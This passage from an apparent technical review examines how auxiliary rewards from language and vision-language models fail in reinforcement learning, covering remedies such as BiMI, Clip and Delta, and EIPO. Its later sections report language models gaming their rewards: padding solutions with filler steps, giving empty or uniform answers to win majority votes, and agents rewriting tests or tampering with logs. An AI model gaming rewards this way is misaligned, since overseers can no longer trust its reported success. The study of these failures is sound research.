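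None of these guarantees would have prevented the hallucinated Oracle if the task reward already favoured it. An auxiliary reward can also conflict with the instructor's goal even when neither conflicts outright with the task reward, because unhackability doesn't carry over from one pair of rewards or goals to another. Suppose an instructor wants the agent to go to the left-hand one of two red doors, but the task reward is the same for both. An auxiliary reward that slightly favours the right-hand door conflicts with the instructor's goal but not with the task reward.

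The definition covers only whether hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict, and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". It also treats both directions alike, although an agent is much less likely to find a complicated policy with a low training return. Their proofs cover finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so they apply to history-dependent language rewards only if the state includes the relevant history. The definition remains a standard reference, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the formal account of reward hacking.

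*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, under which the training reward $\tilde r$ must be correlated with the true reward $r$. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the training reward does worse than the reference policy on the true one:

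$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This definition is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but it works poorly when rewards are sparse. If the reference policy in NetHack is an agent that never finds the Oracle, its true return is zero and no policy can do worse. The true reward also never varies under that policy, so it can't be correlated with anything. The agent that hallucinated the Oracle was therefore not hacking its reward by this definition.

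## What makes divergence less likely?

Neutralisation and limits on the size of a bonus protect the optimal policy, but an agent can still spend most of its training collecting false-positive rewards. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving language rewards less often, by correcting the models that compute them, and by reducing their weight when they hinder learning.

### Rewarding less often

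An agent that receives a raw similarity score at every step can build up a full reward from unrelated behaviour. Huang and colleagues designed BiMI (Binary Mutual Information) to stop this. It rewards the agent at most once per instruction, and reduces that reward if the model signals success too often.

Let $p(l \mid \tau)$ be the model's score for how well the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$ fulfils instruction $l$. The binary part of BiMI gives the agent a reward of 1 the first time this score reaches a threshold $\hat q$, and nothing otherwise. To choose $\hat q$, Huang and colleagues score a calibration set of recordings that match their instructions, and set it so that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them reach it. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 90% of the recordings score 0.31 or more, the threshold is 0.31.

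This calibration limits false negatives, at least for recordings like those in the set. It doesn't guarantee few false positives, because the set contains no incorrect pairs. An agent that falls off a cliff and scores 0.35 for "climb down the ladder" still gets the reward. But unrelated behaviour that stays below the threshold gets no reward, however long it continues.

The other part of BiMI comes from mutual information, a measure of how strongly the instruction and the agent's behaviour depend on each other:

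$$I(l;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(l \mid \tau) - \log p(l)\big].$$

The first term is high when the model finds a match. The second subtracts how common matches with that instruction are in general. Huang and colleagues estimate $p(l)$ from episodes of length $T$ played by the previous version of the policy, as the fraction of steps on which the score reaches the threshold:

$$p(l) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[p(l \mid \tau_t) \ge \hat q]\right].$$

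To make training more stable, they drop the logarithms, which leaves $p(l \mid \tau) - p(l)$. Replacing the score with the binary decision and cutting off negative values gives the final reward:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}}(\tau, l) = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat q] - p(l),\ 0\big).$$

If the model classifies "take the key" as fulfilled on 2% of steps and "climb the ladder" as fulfilled on 60%, taking the key earns 0.98 and climbing the ladder earns only 0.4. The deduction is the same whether the model is wrong on those steps or the agent has actually followed the instruction, so correct behaviour can lose reward too.

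Huang and colleagues tested BiMI with both of their CLIP-based reward models. In each pair of figures below, the first is for PixL2R and the second for ELLM-. (A few scores differ by 0.1 from those in *Overcoming Reward Model Noise*.)

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR (novelty bonus) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Raw similarity score | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
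| One-time binary reward | 0.137 / 0.151 | 31.2 / 29.7 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| BiMI | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
| BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report that BiMI raised scores by an average of 67% for PixL2R and 22% for ELLM-, compared with the raw similarity scores. Nearly all of this gain comes from MiniGrid. The binary reward alone improved scores by an average of 36.5%. They credit the frequency deduction with a further 23 percentage points, but they leave out Crafter, where the deduction lowered both scores. Including Crafter reduces the deduction's contribution to about 8 points.

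The raw scores are also a weak baseline, since agents did worse with them than with no added reward. DEIR is a better baseline, and BiMI alone did worse than DEIR alone in all three games. Adding BiMI to DEIR raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge by 53% with PixL2R and 60% with ELLM-. Huang and colleagues' figure of 65% compares the combination with BiMI alone. In MiniGrid, the gain of about one or two points is no larger than the reported spread. In Crafter, the combination scored lower than plain PPO, probably because the instructions themselves hold the agent back.

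Montezuma's Revenge is therefore the only one of the three games where adding BiMI to the novelty bonus clearly helped. Huang and colleagues suggest that BiMI's rare rewards mark important points in the game, while DEIR encourages the agent to explore between them. Their maps support this, showing that BiMI's rewards were concentrated at key locations and that agents earned very little for falling off cliffs.

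### A stricter threshold

In *VLAW*, accepting a failure as a success does more damage than missing a success. The method trains a world model, a network that generates videos of what would happen if a robot took certain actions. For each type of task, the world model generates 500 attempts, and the robot's policy learns to imitate the ones that a small VLM judges successful. If the VLM accepts a failed attempt, the policy learns to imitate that too.

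The VLM answers whether the robot completed the task, and VLAW accepts the attempt only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8. To test this rule, the researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand:

| | Direct yes-or-no answer | Probability of "yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Successes rejected | 7 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
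| Failures rejected | 10 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The stricter rule raised the number of correct judgements only from 25 to 26. It mainly replaced false positives with false negatives. The share of accepted attempts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%, but the VLM rejected more than half of the successes. VLAW can tolerate these rejections because the world model can always generate more videos, but a robot that learned from rewards for its own attempts would get no reward for most of its successes.

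The sample also has only 18 failures, so the true share of failures that are accepted could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. More than half of the attempts in the sample succeeded. If only 5% had succeeded and the error rates were the same, 18% of the accepted attempts would be real successes, compared with 7% for the direct answer.

Two rounds of VLAW raised the robot's average success rate on five types of task from 46% to 87%. Imitating only its successful real attempts, without generated videos, raised the rate to 75%. These results don't show how much the threshold contributed, since the researchers varied the amount of generated data and the use of real data but not the threshold.

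A threshold removes only the model's low-confidence errors. If a VLM assigns a 95% probability of success to a robot that opened the wrong drawer, the attempt still passes. *TOPReward* instead uses the probability itself as the reward, so an attempt scored at 0.6 earns 0.6, whereas VLAW would give it nothing. This gives the agent some guidance before its first success, but it also rewards doubtful attempts. Under the rule Luo and colleagues derived in *CriticHack*, a failure that scores 0.6 can become more common whenever it replaces behaviour that scores less.

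### Ranking images

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) makes the agent less dependent on any single judgement by having a VLM compare images repeatedly. In the robot experiments, the VLM receives images from the agent's latest episode every 500 steps. It compares each with the best image so far and picks the one closer to fulfilling an instruction such as "open the drawer". Images that win join a list of up to ten candidates. The VLM then compares pairs of candidates, and the results update their ratings under the Elo system used in chess.

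If two candidates have ratings $e_i$ and $e_j$, the expected result for the first is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_j - e_i)/C}},$$

and after the comparison its rating becomes

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i + T(S_i - E_i).$$

$C$ and $T$ are constants, and in the usual system $S_i$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. (The values printed in the paper would lower the winner's rating, which must be a mistake.) With $C = 400$ and $T = 32$, a candidate 200 points ahead of its rival has an expected result of 0.76. Its rating rises by about 8 points if it wins and falls by about 24 if it loses.

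One wrong judgement therefore lowers the better image's rating about as much as three correct ones raise it. If the VLM chooses correctly 80% of the time, the ratings settle where $E_i = 0.8$, which puts the better image about 241 points ahead. Random mistakes narrow the gap but don't reverse the order, as long as the VLM is right more than half the time. But if the VLM makes a systematic mistake, such as consistently preferring an image of the wrong drawer, further comparisons only raise that image's rating.

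The highest-rated image $o^*$ becomes the agent's target, which GoalLadder updates every 5,000 steps. Another network, $\psi$, learns from the agent's own images to compress each one into 16 numbers, and the reward is the negative distance between the current image and the target:

$$r_t = -\lVert \psi(o_t) - \psi(o^*) \rVert .$$

GoalLadder can compute this reward at every step without querying the VLM. On the robot tasks, it needed about 4,500 VLM queries. PEBBLE, which also learns from comparisons, needed around 15,000 of them to do equally well, even though they came from the simulator's true reward.

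Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two classic control problems and five simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. Its agents succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with 45% for RL-VLM-F, which trains a reward model on the same VLM's comparisons. However, they limited RL-VLM-F to GoalLadder's query rate, which is lower than the rate it normally uses. The two methods also compute the reward differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much the ratings helped.

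On the drawer-opening task, GoalLadder even beat agents trained on the simulator's own reward. Those agents sometimes learned to reach the drawer without pulling the handle. But GoalLadder works only for tasks where a single image shows progress, so it can't verify that an agent moved a key before opening a door. Its reward also depends on visual similarity, so a ball one cell short of the green key could receive almost as much reward as a ball beside it.

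### Correcting the model during training

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects the scores from a vision-language model (VLM) as the agent learns. It adds a weighted VLM reward, $r^{\text{VLM}}$, to the task reward in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

In one example of the problem, a robot arm had to open a door. Guided by the VLM's reward, the arm moved to where the gripper should be after opening the door, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never succeeded, so the task reward could not correct it.

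FuRL keeps the VLM fixed and trains two small networks that adjust its image and text embeddings. Whenever the agent succeeds, the images from that episode become positive examples. The loss compares one of these images, $o^{p}$, with an image $o^{n}$ from a failed episode:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\ r^{\text{VLM}}(o^{n}) - r^{\text{VLM}}(o^{p}) + \delta\big).$$

Suppose the margin $\delta$ is 0.1, and the VLM scores the failure at 0.30 and the success at 0.28. The loss is 0.12, and training adjusts the scores until the success scores at least 0.1 higher than the failure. The same loss trains the networks to score later images in a successful episode above earlier ones, so that the reward rises as the arm approaches the goal. However, every image from a failed episode counts as a bad example, even if it shows the arm correctly reaching for the handle.

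These corrections need at least one success, which an agent trapped by the uncorrected reward may never achieve. Fu and colleagues therefore train a second policy on the task reward alone. The two policies take turns controlling the arm within each episode, and both learn from all the experience collected. If the VLM-guided policy gets stuck in a corner, the second policy can move the arm away. But the second policy has no guidance toward the goal, so it may free the arm without ever completing the task. An image of the completed task can help before the first success, because FuRL can rank images from failed episodes by how closely they resemble it.

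Fu and colleagues report that FuRL improved on standard learning algorithms in Meta-World tasks with sparse rewards. Huang and colleagues didn't try adjusting the VLM during training because they thought it would take too many resources to be practical. That objection applies to retraining a large model, but much less to training FuRL's two small networks.

### Fading the auxiliary reward out

If an auxiliary reward is useful mainly at the start of training, the simplest remedy is to reduce its weight over time. This worked badly when Forbes and colleagues tried it in Montezuma's Revenge.

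In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested fading on a much larger scale, training agents on 61 Atari games with RND's novelty bonus and lowering its weight linearly. Overall, fading worked better than a constant weight. But on the games where RND beats plain PPO, the average score was almost the same with fading (384) as with ordinary RND (385), compared with 1 for plain PPO. Fading therefore seems to help mostly in games where the agent didn't need the bonus.

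A fixed schedule also assumes that every task needs less exploration over time. Chen and colleagues' method instead adjusts the bonus's weight automatically. In the game Carnival, it increased the weight near the end of training, and the agent's score rose sharply.

### Making task return a constraint

That method is Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). It allows the agent to collect bonuses only if this costs no task reward. If $J_E$ is the task return and $J_{E+I}$ the return with bonuses included, the aim is

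$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

The agent should choose the policy with the most bonuses among those that earn the highest possible task return. A policy that met this condition exactly would be optimal for the task.

The highest possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains another policy, $\pi_E$, on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. The main policy, $\pi_{E+I}$, learns from

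$$(1+\alpha)\, r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{bonus}},$$

where $\alpha$ changes during training according to

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big[J_E(\pi_{E+I}) - J_E(\pi_E)\big].$$

Suppose the step size $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1, so the task reward counts twice as much as the bonus. If the main policy earns a task return of 8 and the other policy earns 10, $\alpha$ rises to 1.2. The bonus then has $1/2.2 \approx 45\%$ of the task reward's weight, down from 50%. If the main policy earns the higher return, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus counts for more.

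Training two policies would normally require twice as much experience. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues alternate which policy collects data, and they estimate each policy's return from the other's episodes. The estimates are reliable only if the two policies behave similarly.

The first test of EIPO used a small maze with the goal at the top and dots in a corridor at the bottom. The dots moved to new places in every episode, so they kept earning the agent a novelty bonus, much as the noisy television did. They distracted the agent trained with ordinary RND, which did worse than an agent without a bonus, while the EIPO agent did best. EIPO's $\alpha$ fell during the first half-million steps, giving the bonus more weight, and rose once the agent had found the goal.

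For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues calculated how likely one method was to outperform another, with at least five runs per game:

| Comparison | Probability that the first method does better |
|---|---|
| RND against PPO without a bonus | 0.49 |
| EIPO with RND against PPO without a bonus | 0.65 |
| EIPO with RND against fading RND | 0.59 |

RND alone helped in some games and hurt in others, and was no more likely to help than to hurt. EIPO removed much of the harm. On the games where RND beats plain PPO, EIPO averaged 436 against 385 for ordinary RND, but the confidence intervals run from about 100 to over 750, so EIPO may not have improved on RND there.

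The experiments covered only novelty bonuses, although Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO could balance other auxiliary rewards. The gains were less consistent with a different novelty bonus, possibly because the starting value and step size of $\alpha$ need adjusting for each kind of reward. A more basic problem for language rewards is that the constraint protects only task reward that the agent has already learned to earn. The agents that kept returning to the locked door in room A2 of Montezuma's Revenge never reached the goal. If EIPO's other policy hadn't reached it either, both task returns would have been zero and nothing would have raised $\alpha$.

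*CIM* (2022) applies a similar constraint to simulated robots and has the same limitation. It starts by requiring a task return of zero, which any agent satisfies, and raises the requirement as the agent's task return increases. ADOPS (Forbes et al., 2025) compares individual actions instead of whole policies, but it also needs good estimates of the task reward. No constraint on task return would have stopped the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle, because the environment gave it the full task reward.

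### Checking for divergence

The easiest check is to record the task return separately from the total return. If the total rises while the task return stays flat, the agent is probably collecting auxiliary rewards without getting closer to the goal. In room A2, this record would have shown steady auxiliary rewards from the locked door and no task reward.

This check isn't enough when success and failure both increase, as they did for Luo and colleagues' drawer-opening robots. Developers therefore have to record different kinds of failure separately. They also have to watch some episodes, because a flawed task reward makes the task return misleading, as with the hallucinated Oracle.

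A developer can spot false positives before training ends with maps of where the agent earns its rewards, like those Huang and colleagues drew for Montezuma's Revenge. If the camera moves, the developer can instead count the steps between each reward and the goal. Early rewards suggest false positives, and late ones suggest false negatives. Both methods require the agent's true position or progress, which is easy to get in a simulator but harder with a real robot.

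Some tests need no reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues plotted the VLM's score alongside the gripper's distance from its goal over a recording of an expert arm carrying out "press a button from the top". The score followed the arm's progress only loosely. This test needs only one recording, but it can't uncover false positives, which occur when the agent does something the expert wouldn't.

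Huang and colleagues' altered pairs help fill that gap. A developer can make the same alterations and count how many altered pairs still pass the threshold intended for training. If the threshold accepts 90% of the original pairs and 70% of the reversed ones, an agent told to climb down a ladder will often earn a reward for climbing up. The developer should keep the results for each alteration separate, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. The test should also include near misses specific to the task, such as a robot opening the drawer above the right one, because reversing a recording or negating an instruction wouldn't produce them.

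## Does the problem change when the agent is itself a language model?

So far, language models have mostly judged agents that control a game character or a robot. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves, mainly to solve maths problems and write programs. The language model is then the policy, and the prompt gives the goal. The state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). An episode is one complete response.

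The task reward usually comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with a known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This reward is sparse in the same way as BabyAI's. To give the model more to learn from, researchers add a score from a second model for each step of its reasoning. When no known solutions are available, they use the model's own confidence or the agreement among several of its answers as the reward. These self-generated rewards usually replace the task reward, as the VLM's ratings did for the robot arm.

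Most of these experiments use PPO or a simpler related method that samples several responses to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Many also include a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original model.

### Padding a solution with good steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested step scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The scores came from a process reward model, a network that reads a partial solution and rates its latest step. For its training data, another model completed each partial solution eight times, and the latest step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. This rule tends to label useless steps as correct, because they seldom stop a capable model from finding the answer.

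When rewarded only for correct answers, the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct improved from 24.9% to 30.6% on MATH. With step scores added to the reward, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. It had learned to write long series of short, unhelpful steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Solve", which scored 0.93, and the return for its response was 146. The reward for a correct answer was 5, less than the total for six steps that score 0.9 each.

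Padding a solution is like circling the goal on a bicycle, because the model can collect the same kind of reward repeatedly without penalty. Even a step that scores 0.12 adds to the total. Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a constant for each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, but under both rules some artificially padded solutions still scored higher than the originals.

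### Clipping and differencing

They found two remedies that worked better. Let $c_k$ be the score of step $k$ in a solution with $K$ steps. The first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(c_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

If $\eta$ is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.4 gets −0.5. Extra steps can no longer raise the return.

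The second remedy, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} c_k - c_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ c_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. They earn 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the last step earns nothing. The total is 0.9, the score of the first step, because the sum telescopes:

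$$(c_1 - c_2) + (c_2 - c_3) + \dots + c_{K-1} = c_1 .$$

Adding a hundred more steps would not change this total. The calculation resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite order and the first step's score stays in the total. Delta therefore limits the auxiliary reward but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Delta's rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to $c_k$, so training credits each step with its own score and the final result, but not the scores of later steps. This keeps the step scores useful but leaves a small incentive to pad with extra steps, because each one gets credit for its score, while the final answer gets credit only for being correct. Applying Clip first removes that incentive, since no score is then above zero.

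The table gives the accuracy on MATH after training, both when the model always picks the likeliest token and when it samples tokens at random according to their probabilities:

| Reward | Likeliest token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
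| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta clearly prevent the damage, but it is less certain that the step scores then add much. Gao and colleagues compared the combination with rewarding correct answers alone on six models. Sampled accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points on every model. When the models always chose the most likely token, accuracy rose by less than one point on five and fell on the sixth. Gao and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. A model that predicted whether the whole solution was correct made no difference, presumably because the actual correctness check was already available.

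### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the problem on adding up step scores. One wrong step can spoil a calculation however good the others are. Researchers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score for this reason. Cheng and colleagues did the same during training. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

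$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t, \dots, c_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5. Summing the scores from each step onward gives returns of 1.6, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.5, so the first two steps get high returns even though they led to a mistake. Using the minimum instead of the sum gives returns of −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.

In one training example, the model had to rotate a complex number. Its first three steps planned the solution and scored well, while some of the six that carried out the plan contained errors and scored badly. Summing the scores raised the probability of planning and lowered that of calculating. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving the problems. Training collapsed at its 25th step, even when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for correct answers. By the 80th step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B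 averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training.

With the minimum, step scores alone did about as well as checked answers and needed about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the step scores, but the five results in their table average 48.3%, the same as for checked answers. Using step scores for all problems and checked answers for a tenth of them gave 53.3%. Nearly all of that lead comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, and without it the lead is 0.6 points. But the combination also beat checked answers by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models, so it probably helps.

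Using the minimum step score can also be exploited. Unlike a sum, it favours answers with few steps, because each further step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Around training step 270, a model trained on step scores alone began answering problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that no solution follows. The benchmark results come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out this later collapse.

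Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the empty responses, but not every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer and so passed the check. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating such responses as wrong helped little, because the model began repeating itself in ways that the detection program failed to flag.

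### Confidence as the only reward

A process reward model needs labelled steps, and a checking program needs solutions. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did without either. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a language model for being confident in what it writes. For a response of $|o|$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ possible tokens, the reward is

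$$-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \log\big(|V|\, p_i(j)\big),$$

where $p_i(j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ at position $i$. If there were only two possible tokens, an even split would earn 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems. The table compares confidence with checked answers and with agreement, where the model earns the reward for giving its own most common answer. The first two benchmarks test maths and the last two test code:

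| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Checked answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence brought most of the gain in maths and a larger one in code, which the model hadn't practised. This can work because language models tend to be more confident when they are right. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from its own confidence. Before training, it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so the reward probably brought out an ability it already had.

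The same reward failed when the confidence scores came from a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy started adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the score, but the responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scores came from the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents exploitation, but that may hold only for a limited time. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy rose and then fell as training on internal rewards continued.

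### Majority votes

Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers has the clearest record of early gains followed by collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and gave a reward of 1 to every response with the most common answer. If 18 responses give 12, 8 give 15 and the rest give other answers, the 18 earn the reward. If the correct answer is 15, training on that reward makes the model less likely to give it.

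Accuracy on new competition problems nevertheless roughly doubled at its peak. When the model trained on MATH or on older problems from AIME, an American competition, it did about as well as it did when trained with checked answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with checked answers kept improving. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because all its responses agreed.

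*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science questions, correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right result. Both responses earned the full reward. The model could evidently still do the science, at least on these questions, but had learned not to report the result.

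This outcome follows from the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. *No Free Lunch* (2025) argues that confidence rewards also push the model towards a single output. The simplest way to guarantee agreement is to give the same answer to every question, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when problems are hard, this is easier to learn than solving them.

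Three of their remedies worked. Stopping early preserved the peak performance, and a labelled 1% sample of DAPO was enough to choose when to stop. Training on the easiest third of the problems, which can be chosen as the third where the model's answers agree most, prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. So did taking all the votes from the original model before training and keeping them as fixed labels.

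The last result can be reconciled with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose fixed scorer was the one that failed. Their scorer rated new text from the policy, so the policy could learn to write text that scored higher. A fixed label is one stored answer per problem, which the policy can't change. The policy can still learn wrong labels, but it gains nothing from padding or from giving every problem the same answer.

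Other work supports parts of this account. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting accuracy fell sharply on three Qwen models trained on MATH, but stayed stable when the votes came from differently worded versions of each question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent it. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on 30 AIME problems. Accuracy stayed high because the model settled on one answer per problem and had little left to learn from.

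### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how a method can reward wrong answers on many problems without failing from the start. Each training update combines the changes from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors on many problems push the model in the same direction.

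Suppose 64 problems in a batch have wrong labels, and each pushes the model one unit off course. If the directions are unrelated, the pushes mostly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ units. If they are the same, they add up to 64. For errors that are completely random, Wilson and colleagues prove that flipping each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ changes the expected update to

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) \times \text{the update from correct labels}.$$

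With 30% of the rewards flipped, the update is 40% as large but still points the right way.

They tested this on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by estimating the cosine between each reward's expected update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random gave 1.01 (the estimate can slightly exceed 1 by chance). Flipping the same share by a single rule, which marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, gave 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule gave −0.13, so training would have moved the model away from correct answers. Majority vote gave 0.997 and Intuitor's confidence reward gave 0.90.

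This fits the two failures described above. A process reward model that overrates filler makes the same mistake on every problem, so the errors add up quickly. A majority vote's mistakes are at first specific to each problem, but this changes once the model begins to answer 0 to everything. Wilson and colleagues didn't test that stage, since their training runs were short and they report results only up to step 20.

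Even in 20 steps, votes were not a full substitute for checked answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's single-response accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with votes, close to the 26.2 points with checked answers. But the accuracy of its majority answer among 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for checked answers. With votes, the model mainly learned to give on the first attempt the answer it would already have reached by majority. Not every vote-based method has this limit. Wilson and colleagues cite TTRL, which raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark from 66.4% to 85.2%.

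### What carries over from gridworlds and games

The main difference from gridworlds and games is that the starting policy doesn't act at random. Before Gao and colleagues trained it, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct already solved a quarter of the MATH problems, and it solved 56% at least once in 16 attempts. The reward for correct answers is sparse within a response, but the model earns it often. This leaves less room for an auxiliary reward to help, which may be why Clip and Delta brought such small gains over rewarding checked answers alone. An auxiliary reward can also damage the ability the model already has. Training with raw step scores left it well below where it had started, whereas an agent that begins with random behaviour has little ability to lose.

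This advantage disappears on problems that the starting model never solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can explore. On those problems, checked answers give no more guidance than the distant key does in Montezuma's Revenge. Step scores would be most valuable there, but they may also be least reliable. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models only on problems for which a larger model had produced both right and wrong answers, so the hardest problems were missing from the data.

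Checking is also easier than for a robot. A program can compare two numbers without interpreting a camera image, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, checking one problem in ten was enough. But such a check covers only the final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a valid derivation. The repetitive responses that ended Cheng and colleagues' training run also passed because only their final answers were checked.

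Language-model agents that use tools can take hundreds of steps before anyone can check the result, for instance when repairing a large program. This gives designers more reason to score each step, but it also makes adding up the scores more dangerous. At the weights Gao and colleagues used, 200 steps that each score 0.9 would earn 180, compared with 5 for finishing the task. Delta would keep the total from the step scores at 1 or less. But limiting the auxiliary reward doesn't protect the check itself. Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests and tampering with logs among the ways such agents can obtain unearned reward. In BabyAI, by contrast, none of the agent's actions can affect the verifier.
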